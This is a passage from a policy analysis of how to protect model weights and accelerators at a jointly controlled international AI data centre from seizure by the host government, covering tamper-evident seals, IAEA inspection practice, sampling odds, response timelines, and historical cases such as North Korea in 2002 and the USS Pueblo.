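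*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that commercial hardware controls are not usually designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels for model weights, and the top two cover theft by state-sponsored groups and the most capable governments. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), RAND strongly recommends confidential computing at those levels, when it is available, and requires it to include protections against physical attack. Intel, AMD and Nvidia do not claim that their products meet that requirement, so the builders of a shared site would have to add the physical protection themselves.

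### Could a state defeat the best enclosures?

Petrie and Aarne conclude that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but the cost per device is hard to estimate. They rely on public literature and mention rumours that private US government projects have more advanced defences. If the rumours are true, the best enclosures may be stronger than outsiders think, though governments may also have secret methods of attack.

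Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is less optimistic about the hardware now on sale. She accepts that cameras and locked cages help to deter rogue employees in normal cases, but in a dispute between treaty partners she considers extracting keys through physical access "relatively low-hanging fruit". The studies of 2025 and 2026 support her view. But her argument is about confidential computing in commercial servers and she does not assess level 4 enclosures, so her view and that of Petrie and Aarne could both be right.

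CNAS is more hopeful about future hardware. It argues that existing mechanisms need significant hardening, but that government and industry investment could make them work reliably despite physical attacks. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) are more guarded in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Their report, based on a workshop that included hardware security specialists, lists robust protection against attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors" as an open challenge. Ansari doubts that absolute protection is the right goal and argues that treaties should rely on tamper evidence, as nuclear inspections do. Tamper evidence would help only against a covert holder.

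Most of these authors could agree that a determined state would eventually open one enclosure. That may be enough to expose the weights, unless the device erases them first. The safety of the computing power depends on how much it costs to open each server, and nobody has published a good estimate of that. Petrie and Aarne recommend that outside specialists try to break any proposed enclosure before anyone relies on it. The partners in the example could give such a team ten sealed servers, whose accelerators would cost $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the price of all the accelerators on the site. What the team spends on opening the last few servers would give a rough estimate of the cost per server. A government with better equipment might spend less, so the partners should treat the estimate as the most a state would have to pay.

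## Tamper evidence: what a broken seal shows, and to whom

Ansari models the case for tamper evidence on nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons, has used the same type of metal seal since the 1960s. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States spent years trying to *defeat* seals, meaning to open them and then close or replace them without anyone noticing. The agency's practice and the team's results are the best guide to whether seals on AI servers would work.

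### How a seal records an opening

A seal has to break easily and be hard to copy, since the holder could otherwise replace a broken seal with an identical one. Each seal therefore needs a random feature that nobody can reproduce, and the inspectors need their own record of that feature.

The IAEA's metal seal is about the size of a coin and closes a loop of wire around a door handle, cask or cabinet. *Of Broken Seals and Broken Promises* (Weichselbraun, 2019) describes how the seal is used, based on anthropological fieldwork at the agency. Technicians drop molten solder inside the seal's cap, scratch it by hand as it hardens, photograph the scratches and file the photograph under the seal's serial number. At the nuclear site, an inspector threads the wire, knots it and snaps the cap over the knot, which also hides the scratches. Up to three years later, an inspector cuts the wire and takes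 the seal back to Vienna, where technicians open it and compare the scratches with the photograph. Each seal costs up to $40, of which $3 is material and the rest administration. At $40 each, sealing all 1,250 servers at the example site would cost about $50,000, compared with $400 million for the accelerators.

Other seals take their random feature from the material itself. Washington State University's *New technology safeguards radioactive weapons and waste* describes one made of tiny particles in a polymer, which scatter laser light into a unique pattern. The IAEA has developed a seal that an inspector can check on the spot with a handheld reader. With a seal like this, inspectors at an AI site could find a mismatch while they were still there to examine the sealed server.

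A wire seal shows only whether someone used the opening it passes through, so a holder might cut through the back of the server instead. Partners could weld the casing shut on every side and photograph the seams and surfaces. To get in undetected, a holder would then have to repair the cut metal closely enough to match the photographs. But at the 5% annual failure rate assumed earlier, about 420 of the site's servers would need opening for repairs each year, or eight a week. Each time, the partners' staff would have to watch the work, reseal the server and take new photographs.

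### Cameras, logs and signed messages

Cameras can cover the time between visits. The IAEA has over 1,400 of them, in housings designed to reveal tampering, with long-lasting batteries in case the site's power fails. Three layers of cryptographic protection help reviewers recognise altered footage. The agency receives the data live, or its inspectors review it on site. At the example site, a camera could show someone carrying a server out of the hall, but it could miss what a technician did to a server in its rack if his back blocked the view.

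Each server could also keep a log of events such as a power cut, an opened lid or a change of software. To stop the host from rewriting the log unnoticed, the server would add to each entry a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it. Changing an old entry would change every later fingerprint. If the server sent the latest fingerprint to the partners each day, they could compare it with the full log at the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne want their rule-checking processor to have enough memory for months of logs.

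Petrie and Aarne also suggest investigating any accelerator that misses a scheduled "all is well" message. The partners would send a fresh random number each time for the server to sign, so the host could not replay old messages. The difficulty is deciding how long a gap between messages to tolerate. With hourly messages, 1,250 servers would send 30,000 a day. If harmless faults stopped one in 1,000, the partners would see 30 missed messages a day, too many to investigate individually.

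They could instead react only when a server misses several consecutive messages, but the allowance has to be shorter than the time needed to open a server. Opening one took half a day in the earlier cost example, so with a 24-hour allowance a holder could disconnect a server, open it, copy the weights and reconnect it before anyone investigated. A three-hour allowance would be much safer, but it would still produce false alarms because faults come in clusters, as when a failed network switch cuts off a whole row of servers. The length of the allowance would matter less if the server erased its signing key on sensing an intrusion, because it could then never resume the messages.

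### The Los Alamos tests

Johnston and Garcia, in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that the Los Alamos team had studied 94 seals, both passive and electronic, and learned to defeat all 94. A press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory on an early study gave times from three seconds to two hours, with an average of four minutes. The team later extended its work to 244 designs, and Johnston (2006), in *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, gave these results:

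| Measure | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent at the container | 43 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $5 | $78 |
| Cost of each further attack | 9 cents | 62 cents |
| Time to devise a successful attack | 12 minutes | 2.3 hours |

The seal designs' prices varied by a factor of 10,000, but each extra dollar added only about a quarter of a second to the attack time, and advanced technology helped little. Over half of the designs were in use for critical applications, and about 19% had a role in nuclear safeguards. At the median speed, one person could defeat 1,250 seals in about 15 hours, though getting through the casings behind them would take much longer.

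Whether an attack counts as a defeat depends on how closely the inspector looks. In *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston and Garcia sort defeats into four grades, from easiest to hardest, by the inspection they can fool: the normal procedure, an unusually careful examination of the outside, an examination of the inside as well after opening the seal, and the best forensic methods available. They placed about 15% of 289 defeats, on 198 designs, in the hardest grade because they knew of no technique that could reveal them. A sufficiently careful inspection might therefore have caught most of the others.

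The tests may overstate or understate how easy the seals are to defeat. Sponsors rarely paid for blind trials of whether inspectors could detect an attack, and usually accepted a description or a demonstration instead, so some defeats might have failed against a suspicious inspector. But manufacturers and users often gave the team a single sample and wanted it back undamaged, while the host of the example site would have 1,250 specimens to work with.

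Johnston says that simple countermeasures usually exist, but inspectors have to know a seal's weak points, look for the likely attacks and have seen examples of attacked seals. He wants independent assessors to test a seal early and repeatedly, and he would reject any assessment that found no vulnerabilities. Johnston and Garcia add that security managers often relax when they hear that a simple fix exists, and then never apply it. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, notes that few seals seem designed for disarmament, although better ones are possible.

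He also proposes an *anti-evidence* seal, which stores secret information and erases it when someone opens the container. A conventional seal has to preserve the sign of an intrusion until an inspector arrives, which gives the holder time to hide the sign or fit a counterfeit. With an anti-evidence seal, the holder has no sign to hide and would have to recreate information it never had. The Los Alamos team developed more than 20 such seals. A server that erases its signing key on intrusion works on the same principle, which is probably the most useful idea in the seal research for partners.

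### How the IAEA combines seals, cameras and visits

The IAEA uses seals alongside cameras and verification in the field. According to the IAEA's *Small device big effect*, it verified over 17,000 passive seals in 2021, including some that protected its own cameras. The IAEA also reports that it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

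When technicians in Vienna cannot verify a seal, the inspector's response depends on what the seal protected. Weichselbraun explains that if the seal closed a box of inspection equipment overnight, resetting the equipment may be enough. If it protected a large amount of nuclear material, the inspector can review camera footage and question the operator. The agency then has to return urgently and recount everything that was under the seal.

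Recounting uranium can reveal diversion because less is left behind, but it doesn't work for model weights because copying them leaves the original file unchanged. A recount at the example site could reveal a missing server, but if a seal failed, partners could not tell from the contents whether the holder had copied the weights.

IAEA technicians told Weichselbraun that nobody had defeated the metal seal in more than 40 years of service. She quotes Johnston's reply that defeated seals are by definition never detected. Long use without a known failure is therefore weak evidence that a seal is secure. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, a paper by vulnerability assessors, warns that seals are among the safeguards most at risk of becoming "security theater", which looks protective but provides little protection.

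### What inspectors would find by sampling

At the example site, inspectors from the four partners would compare each seal and casing with photographs that each partner keeps outside the host country. Suppose they check 150 of the 1,250 servers and the host has tampered with 25. The chance that the first tampered server is left out of the sample is 1,100/1,250, or 88%. If it is left out, the chance for the second is 1,099/1,249, and so on. Multiplying all 25 fractions gives about a 4% chance that the sample misses every tampered server, so the inspectors would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.

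This assumes that they recognise every defeated seal they see. If they recognise only half, each tampered server has a 6% chance of exposing the host, and the overall probability falls to about 79%. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of servers. The 256 servers in the last row hold as many accelerators as DeepSeek used to train V3.

| Servers tampered with | Inspectors recognise every defeated seal | They recognise half | They recognise one in ten |
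|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 6% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 47% | 27% | 6% |
| 25 | 96% | 79% | 26% |
| 256 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 96% |

Even with poor seals, sampling would catch a host that diverted a large part of the computing power, but it would mostly miss the theft of one copy of the weights, which requires opening only one server.

The figures for bulk diversion are probably too favourable. They rest on the assumption that each defeated seal gives inspectors a separate chance to notice something, but a host would use the same method every time. If that method were among the 15% that no known technique can reveal, inspectors would find nothing in any row. The sample also has to stay secret until the inspectors arrive, or the host could keep the tampered servers out of it.

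More inspection helps somewhat with the single server. If inspectors drew a new random sample of 150 every month and recognised every defeated seal, they would have a 78% chance of finding it within a year, and finding it would take about eight months on average. They could also check every seal. At 15 minutes each, that would take 312 hours, or about a week's work for eight people, which is affordable for a site this valuable. Forensic examination is much slower, so it would be sensible to check every seal quickly and run laboratory tests on a sample. But even if inspectors checked every server and recognised half of all defeated seals, they would miss the theft half the time, and when they did find it, the holder would already have the copy.

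### False accusations and convenient accidents

An inspector can also accuse an honest host. According to Johnston and Garcia, inspectors who become quicker to suspect tampering miss fewer attacks but make more false accusations. They consider the two errors about equally undesirable for most uses. A false accusation between governments could end the agreement that the seals were meant to support.

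Suppose carts, cables and careless technicians damage 1% of the seals between visits, or about 12 across the example site. Inspectors checking a random sample of 150 would then find at least one damaged seal on more than three-quarters of visits, even if the host were honest. A host that had opened one server could blame a technician, and its explanation would sound like an honest host's. An IAEA inspector told Weichselbraun that when seals fail verification, "everyone's trying to come up with a credible story."

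Accidents are unlikely to explain a large number of damaged seals. If 12 damaged seals are normal, chance would rarely produce more than 20, and a host that had visibly broken 25 others would have about 37 to explain. The partners could record the normal rate in the first year and investigate when the count rose well above it. A host might damage seals on purpose from the beginning to make the normal rate look high. Johnston and Garcia describe burglars who use a similar trick, setting off a bank's alarm night after night until the police stop hurrying.

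The partners could avoid arguing about motives by treating any server with a broken seal as compromised, whatever the explanation, and withdrawing its keys until a joint team had examined it. Johnston and Garcia accept high false-alarm rates where suspect items are cheap to discard or reliable forensic tests are available. A server with $320,000 of accelerators is expensive to discard, so the partners would need the tests. The host would also want its own staff present at every inspection, taking their own photographs, in case a partner's inspector damaged a seal to create a pretext.

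### Covert and open holders

Tamper evidence deters a covert holder only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If stolen weights are worth $500 million to the holder and inspectors have a 12% chance of catching the theft, the penalty would have to exceed about $4.2 billion. If the holder tampers with 25 servers to gain 200 accelerators worth $8 million and has a 96% chance of being caught, a penalty of $8.4 million would be enough. These figures assume that the holder keeps what it took and that the partners can impose the penalty.

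A holder who breaks a seal openly has already accepted the penalty. In August 2005, workers at a uranium plant in Isfahan cut the IAEA's seals after Iran had announced in a letter that it would resume work there. The IAEA learned nothing from the broken seals that it had not learned from the letter. Weichselbraun notes that the IAEA could still monitor the plant because its other surveillance continued.

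An open holder can also bar the inspectors. The IAEA (2026) reports that it told Iran in January that, without declarations and access to the affected sites, it could not conclude that no nuclear material had been diverted. Iran replied on 2 February that normal safeguards were legally untenable after acts of aggression and continuing threats. The refusal does not show that Iran diverted anything. A government that had seized the example site could likewise turn inspectors away on the first day.

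Tamper evidence may still help against a holder that acts covertly at first and openly later, because practising on the shared servers could leave traces that warn its partners. A holder that could practise on its own servers would avoid that risk.

What a broken seal means also depends on what the parties have agreed. Iran's removal of IAEA seals from centrifuge equipment in 2004 damaged the agency's monitoring more than the 2005 removal did, but caused no comparable outcry. Weichselbraun attributes the difference to an agreement Iran made with France, Germany and the United Kingdom between the two removals, under which it voluntarily accepted seals to build confidence.

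### Proposals for AI hardware

The best-developed AI proposal is Petrie and Aarne's sealed rule-checking processor, which they call a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. They argue that tamper evidence is enough to verify how the holder has used its accelerators so far. To guarantee future use, the device would also have to disable itself before an attacker could get round the rules. Tamper-evident casings could be quicker to build because they probably need no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and data centres typically have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne concede that intruders can apparently break some Cold War seals, but think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without detection. The sampling figures support them on bulk diversion, but don't show that the weights would be secure.

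A seal also gives no evidence of tampering before it was applied. If a saboteur altered an accelerator at the factory, its casing would pass every inspection. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore want all parties to be satisfied with the security and monitoring of the supply chain for the casings and processors.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates tamper-evident chips as highly feasible, with a development time of one to five years. Its version combines video surveillance, seals or special packaging, and possibly signed reports checked remotely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) proposes adding evidence that does not depend on the casing, such as whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Checking a sample of seals would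 probably miss the theft of a single copy, but these sources might reveal it because several employees would have to know.

Very little of this has been seriously tested. Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or stress-tested, and listed suitable server enclosures as an open research problem. Petrie and Aarne proposed a project to survey seals, locks and cameras, try them under realistic data-centre conditions, including maintenance, and then hire outsiders to attack them. Researchers have tested signed reports more thoroughly, with discouraging results. In 2026 the DDRop team forged them on Intel servers.

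A blind trial would be an inexpensive first step. One team would tamper with some of the sealed servers in a batch, and inspectors would examine the whole batch without knowing which ones. The trial would measure what share of defeated seals the inspectors recognise and what share of intact ones they wrongly report, replacing the guesses of one-half and 1% used here.

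## Why evidence and slow detection depend on others being able to respond

Even if the seals at the example site worked perfectly and inspectors recognised every broken one, the partners would know if the host opened a server, but the host would still have it. The value of that knowledge depends on what the partners can do with it, and how soon.

### The argument step by step

1. Evidence stops nothing by itself. A broken seal, a camera picture or a missing hourly message informs the partners while the holder carries on working. The IAEA describes its own role in similar terms: by detecting diversion early, it can "alert the world".
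2. The information helps only if somebody can act on it. Partners might withhold signatures, stop supplies, cut the site's power or use force.
3. Acting takes time. The partners have to detect the seizure, decide on a response and carry it out, and all of this has to fit within the holder's time to use:

   detection time + decision time + action time < time to use

4. The action must still matter once the holder has what it wanted. Cutting the power on day 20 stops the machines, but it does not recover a file that the holder copied on day 1.

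Better seals and sensors shorten only the detection time, while stronger casings lengthen the time to use. Neither affects how long governments take to agree. The time to use also depends on the seizer's goal, so the same response can be early enough to protect the computing power but far too late to protect the weights.

### A 17-day response at the example site

Suppose the host seizes the site openly and the partners know within an hour, because the cameras show soldiers or the hourly messages stop. They take seven days to decide on a response and ten more to carry it out. Opening every server would take the holder 31 days at the rate assumed earlier, so the partners respond before the holder has finished. But in those 17 days the holder has opened about 680 servers containing 5,440 accelerators, more than two and a half times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

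| What the holder wants | Time to use | Is a 17-day response in time? |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the weights | Half a day | No, it is more than two weeks late |
| 256 working servers, as many accelerators as DeepSeek used | 6.4 days | No, it is more than ten days late |
| A new model that takes as much computing as V3 | About 27 days | Yes, if the action also stops opened servers |
| Every server | 31 days | Yes, though about 680 are already open |

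The 27 days are the time the holder would need to match the computing DeepSeek used to train V3, which was 2,048 accelerators for 56 days, or about 115,000 accelerator-days. The holder gains 320 accelerators a day. If it puts each one to work immediately, it will have accumulated 160 × *t*² accelerator-days by day *t*, which reaches 115,000 on about day 27. By day 17 it would have done about 40% of the training. A real training run would not divide its work so perfectly, which makes 27 days too short, but the site's accelerators are faster than DeepSeek's, which makes it too long. A leading model might need far more computing than V3 and take correspondingly longer.

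Deciding faster would limit the computing power the holder gains. If the partners took one day to decide instead of seven, the holder would have about 440 servers open when the partners acted. To protect the weights, the partners would have to decide and act within 11 hours of learning about the seizure, and their action would have to reach a workbench in another country, which governments are unlikely to manage. A casing that took more than 17 days to open, over 34 times as long as the example assumes, would give them enough time without any change in their procedures.

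Slow detection gives the holder more time to tamper. If the partners relied only on monthly visits, tampering that began at a random moment would go unnoticed for 15 days on average. The whole response would then take 32 days, long enough for a holder working at full speed to open every server.

### What each action can reach

Withdrawing permissions is the quickest action, because the partners can do it without going near the site. But a server the holder has opened no longer needs the partners' signatures. On day 17, withdrawing permissions would affect only the 570 servers still sealed, and only until the holder opened those too.

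Partners can make the refusal automatic by issuing permissions that expire. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes chips that stop working unless they receive an update, for example every three months, signed by a set number of parties. Three months would be too long at the example site, because a holder that seized the site just after an update could open every server before the next one was due.

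Cutting the power stops every machine, whether or not it has been opened. Brookings notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can take large computing clusters offline. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 interrupted the power supply and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage.

Responding is difficult because the host controls its own electricity grid. The partners could install a remote shutdown switch, as Forethought proposes for its international project, but the switch would be in a building the host now occupies, and the host's engineers might bypass it. The remaining options are sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike, and partners would be reluctant to use any of them against a government that was recently an ally.

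A power cut also works better against a large site than a small one. The example site's 12 megawatts would be hard to replace quickly. But the eight accelerators in one server draw only 9.6 kilowatts, so a holder could move a server elsewhere and run the stolen model on a small diesel generator. Even the 256 servers that match DeepSeek's cluster would need about 2.5 megawatts, plus cooling. Destroying the site would also not destroy any copy of the weights that had already been moved elsewhere.

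### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The IAEA has worked on a version of this problem for decades. It starts with *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn diverted nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It then sets a *timeliness goal*, a target for how soon its inspectors should detect the diversion. The table uses figures from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001).

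| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA says that detection time should roughly match conversion time, but it may allow longer if it has already concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It pessimistically assumes that the state has already built every facility it needs, tested its processes on dummy components and assembled the bomb's non-nuclear parts. The equivalent assumption for AI hardware is that the holder has practised on its own servers, and the half-day figure is based on this assumption too.

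The goals don't fully meet the condition even on paper. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the components about three weeks before the next one. The goals also allow no time for anyone to decide or act after detection. Other countries would have a little longer than the table suggests, because conversion time excludes transport and final assembly.

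The IAEA kept the same conversion times in the 2022 edition of its glossary, but it now plans how often to inspect each state individually, based on factors that include the state's technical capabilities and how well it cooperates.

The same rule is impractical for model weights. If the holder can open a server and copy the weights in half a day, inspectors would have to check all 1,250 servers twice a day. Only automatic signals could check that often, and the partners would still need time to respond. Stolen plutonium needs weeks of further work in most forms, so other countries have some chance to interfere. Weights are usable as soon as the holder can read them and load them onto a working server. Computing power is more like nuclear material, because the holder accumulates it gradually and needs weeks of work with it to produce a new model.

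### North Korea, 2002 to 2006

North Korea had frozen its plutonium facilities at Nyongbyon under a 1994 agreement with the United States, and IAEA inspectors stayed to monitor the freeze. In October 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium enrichment programme. The consortium carrying out the agreement responded on 14 November by suspending deliveries of heavy oil. On 12 December North Korea announced that it was ending the freeze because of the suspension. It asked the IAEA to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise take action itself.

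The December dates come from the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002), a report to its board written that month. The later dates come from the agency's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2002 | North Korea cuts most of the seals at its reactor and disables surveillance equipment |
| 22 December | It cuts all the seals at the pond that holds over 8,000 spent fuel rods, and disables the cameras |
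| 23–24 December | It removes seals at the fuel fabrication and reprocessing plants, and disables the cameras at the second |
| 27 December | It orders the inspectors out |
| 31 December | The last two inspectors leave |
| 6 January 2003 | The IAEA's board calls on North Korea to cooperate |
| 11 January | North Korea's declared withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty takes effect |
| 12 February | The board refers the matter to the UN Security Council |
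| 9 April | The Security Council expresses "concern" |
| 9 October 2006 | North Korea reportedly carries out its first nuclear test |
| 14 October 2006 | The Security Council imposes sanctions |

The fact sheet dates the first cutting of seals to 22 December, but the report and a press release from the IAEA (2002) both give the 21st. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Chronology* confirms that the inspectors left on 31 December. They took the cut seals home, according to the IAEA, and left the nuclear material unmonitored.

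Detection was about as fast as it could be, because North Korea had announced its intentions nine days earlier and two inspectors lived at the site. Experts told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that North Korea could extract weapons-grade plutonium from the rods within weeks. Joe Biden, then a US senator, told the newspaper that the country could build four or five more weapons within months.

The IAEA's planning figure for spent fuel was one to three months. The Security Council issued a statement of concern 108 days after North Korea cut the seals at the pond, which was beyond the upper end of that range. It imposed sanctions almost four years after the seals were cut, and five days after the test.

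The test date shows only that North Korea had a nuclear device by October 2006. It may have had one much earlier. Either way, other governments had more than three years before the test to find an effective response, and they did not find one. They had also suspended oil shipments, one of their main forms of pressure, over the enrichment programme before North Korea touched a seal, so they could not threaten to suspend them again over the plutonium.

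Later negotiations brought inspectors back in July 2007. They confirmed that five facilities had shut down and sealed them again, but North Korea ended all cooperation in April 2009. A government that seized the example site might similarly agree, under pressure, to return the servers. The partners could count the servers but could not confirm that the government had deleted every copy of the weights.

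### Objections

A government that expects to be punished for seizing AI hardware may never try, even if the punishment would come years later. This deterrence is probably the main benefit of evidence. Petrie and Aarne argue that protections need not be perfect, only strong enough that most actors, in most circumstances, would lose more by cheating than they would gain.

A holder that acts openly is certain to be found out, so deterrence depends on whether it believes the partners will carry out their threat. If it values the weights at $500 million and sees a one-in-four chance of punishment, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the punishment came four years later and the holder discounted future losses by 20% a year, the penalty would have to exceed about $4.1 billion. A government that expects to lose office or a war before then might discount the penalty almost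 entirely. North Korea went ahead in full view of the inspectors, though one case can't show how many other governments the fear of punishment has restrained. A penalty can still persuade the holder to stop after deterrence has failed, if the partners offer to lift it in return.

A holder may also depend on others for spare parts, software updates or skilled staff for months after the seizure. This seriously constrains a holder that wants computing power. At the rate of interruptions per accelerator in Meta's Llama 3 run, a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would stop about once a day. If foreign engineers had been running the site and went home, the holder might lose weeks.

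Replacement parts would be less of a problem, at least for the accelerators. At the 5% failure rate assumed earlier, 256 servers would lose about 100 accelerators a year, and the holder could take spares from the other 424 servers it had opened by day 17. Refusing to sell the holder newer chips would hurt it only after several years, as its old ones became outdated. A holder that only wants to run the stolen model needs one working server and a few technicians, but no updates.

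The partners may hesitate or disagree, so seven days may be optimistic. At the example site, if two partners side with the host, the host has enough signatures and no reason to seize anything. No such voting rule covers cutting the power, so the partners would have to negotiate one or act separately.

The partners could shorten the delay by agreeing on triggers in advance, with the mildest measures first. Stopping the site on suspicion is fairly cheap. If its $400 million of accelerators are useful for 2.7 to 3.9 years, each idle day costs about $300,000 to $400,000. In a day, a holder working at full speed opens servers containing $12.8 million of accelerators. The partners could therefore withhold their signatures immediately and argue afterwards. They would be much less willing to commit to an automatic military strike, since a failed network cable might set it off. And no treaty can guarantee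 that a partner will do what it promised.

The strongest objection to relying on late responses is that an advantage from AI might be irreversible. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues warned in 2024 that, if AI became powerful enough, breaking a rule could have consequences nobody could recover from, or could leave nobody able to punish the violator. They give this as a reason to enforce rules on the chip itself, so that the violation never happens. A holder that expected either outcome would have little reason to fear a penalty in four years' time.

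The strength of the objection depends on how far ahead the seized model would put the holder, and for how long. If the partners had stored an encrypted copy of the model abroad, any three of them could combine their shares of the key and run it themselves. This is one of the few responses that still matter after the holder has copied the weights. It would limit the holder's advantage, but it would also turn one jointly controlled system into two rival ones. The copy would not help much if a few weeks of exclusive use were enough to gain a lasting lead, or if the partners had no spare data centre.

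### When evidence alone is enough

Petrie and Aarne think that tamper-evident casings suit cases where inspectors can reach the accelerators and nobody needs to stop misuse immediately. A delayed response is enough only if the holder has more to lose from being found out than it gains by cheating, the gain takes longer to obtain than the partners take to respond, and the partners can do something that affects the machines the holder has already opened.

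A treaty that limits the size of training runs could meet all three requirements. Suppose the host owns the accelerators and its own models, and has promised not to train anything as large as V3. It secretly breaks the seals on 256 servers and begins a 56-day run. Inspectors who check 150 random servers every month would almost certainly find at least one broken seal within 30 days, as long as they recognise the host's method. A 17-day response would then end the run by day 47, nine days before it was due to finish.

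This margin is narrow. With 512 servers the host could finish in 28 days, possibly before the next visit. The partners could respond by visiting every two weeks, by checking signed reports from each server between visits, or by making the host's next licence depend on a clean inspection.

If the holder acts openly, none of these requirements is met for the weights at the jointly controlled site. Only a response inside the server, before the holder reaches the memory, would come early enough to protect them.

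## Tamper response: how a sealed device senses intrusion and erases its keys

Anyone who seizes a site by force can keep everyone else away from the servers, so the servers have to destroy their own secrets. Before devices could do this, people on site had to. Two American crews tried to destroy their secrets as a foreign military closed in, and official reviews describe how much they destroyed.

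### The *Pueblo* and the EP-3

North Korea captured the USS *Pueblo*, an American intelligence ship, on 23 January 1968. The ship carried ten cipher machines of four types, along with manuals, spare parts and lists of keys. The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed the loss after North Korea released the crew eleven months later. According to NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), the crew had about 30 to 45 minutes to deal with the machines. They knocked components off the circuit boards with hammers and left the pieces on the floor. One machine and its rotors took 15 to 20 minutes. The room was too crowded to use a sledgehammer effectively, and nobody had time to touch the spare parts. By the time the crew got to the last machine, the North Koreans had boarded and nobody could find a hammer. NSA thought it highly probable that North Korea could assemble working examples of three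 of the four types.

The crew did little better with the documents. Smoke filled the room where technicians were trying to burn them, so the men moved the burning cans onto the deck. About ten minutes later gunfire wounded several of them, one fatally, and the work never properly resumed. NSA could confirm the destruction of only three documents, which sailors had tied to a tool box and thrown overboard. NSA's *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* estimates that North Korea captured 50 to 80% of the classified documents and the crew destroyed only about 5% of the interception equipment beyond repair. The crew had received an order to prepare for destruction fairly early, but did not start until the North Koreans opened fire.

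Besides lacking time, the crew had never practised emergency destruction and still had keys for November and December 1967 that they should already have destroyed. NSA judged that the damage to American cryptography would have been negligible if the ship had carried only authorised material and the crew had trained.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft with 24 people aboard. The EP-3 landed on China's Hainan Island 29 minutes later, and the crew handed it over about 26 minutes after that. Official reviewers disagreed about whether the crew had enough time to get rid of the sensitive material aboard. One Navy investigation found that the crew had "very little time prior to landing", according to CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*. But *EP-3 Damage Assessment*, a joint 2001 review by the US Navy and NSA, concluded that the crew had enough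 time to throw all the sensitive material out of the aircraft. Its investigators mostly blamed the military for not preparing the crew, according to The Intercept's *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017).

Only one crew member had ever taken part in an in-flight destruction drill. The crew attacked the laptops with a dull hatchet. Someone used the metal box of cipher keys as a hammer, and it sprang open and scattered its contents. They even destroyed the pilots' emergency checklists. Investigators believe China copied the hard drives of two computers containing software for analysing foreign signals. The crew tore up the remaining paper keys by hand, and American experts showed they could reassemble pieces torn in the same way.

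The crew had much more success with the cipher machines. They left 16 aboard but erased the keys in all of them, using a function that overwrites the memory several times. The U.S. Navy and NSA reviewers called it 100% effective. NSA designs such machines on the assumption that an enemy will eventually get hold of one, and within 15 hours it had replaced almost all the keys that remained on the aircraft. The reviewers wanted the military to protect its other secrets similarly, for example by encrypting laptops. Partners in an AI site have even more reason to do this, because they cannot replace stolen weights as NSA replaced the keys.

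### From intrusion to erasure

An automatic device replaces the crew with sensors, a small controller that decides whether a reading means tampering, and a circuit that erases the key.

The usual sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine printed track that winds back and forth to cover the inside of the casing. The device runs a small current through the track and measures its resistance, which changes if a hole cuts the track or a metal tool connects two parts of it. The device can also measure *capacitance*, how much electric charge neighbouring tracks store at a given voltage. Capacitance depends on the distance between the tracks and the material around them, so a tool can change it without breaking anything.

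Radio sensing monitors the space inside the casing. A transmitter sends a signal that reflects off the walls and components, and a receiver compares the reflected pattern with an earlier recording. An object that enters the casing changes the pattern. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding sensors for radiation, lasers, abnormal voltage, temperature and sudden temperature changes. They also suggest spreading sensors around the device and letting each trigger the response independently, so that an attacker cannot defeat them all by disabling one. But each sensor can then also cause a false alarm.

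The device must finish erasing the key before an attacker reaches the erasing circuit. Suppose the circuit is 5 cm from the wall and the device reads its sensors every millisecond. A drill advancing 1 cm a second would take five seconds to reach the circuit, which gives the device about 5,000 readings to detect it. A fragment travelling at 1,000 metres a second would cover the same distance in 0.05 milliseconds, probably between two readings. This is an extreme case of the fast penetration Weingart warned about. Designers can reduce the risk by storing the key so that wrecking the circuit also destroys the key.

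### Why a loss of power counts as tampering

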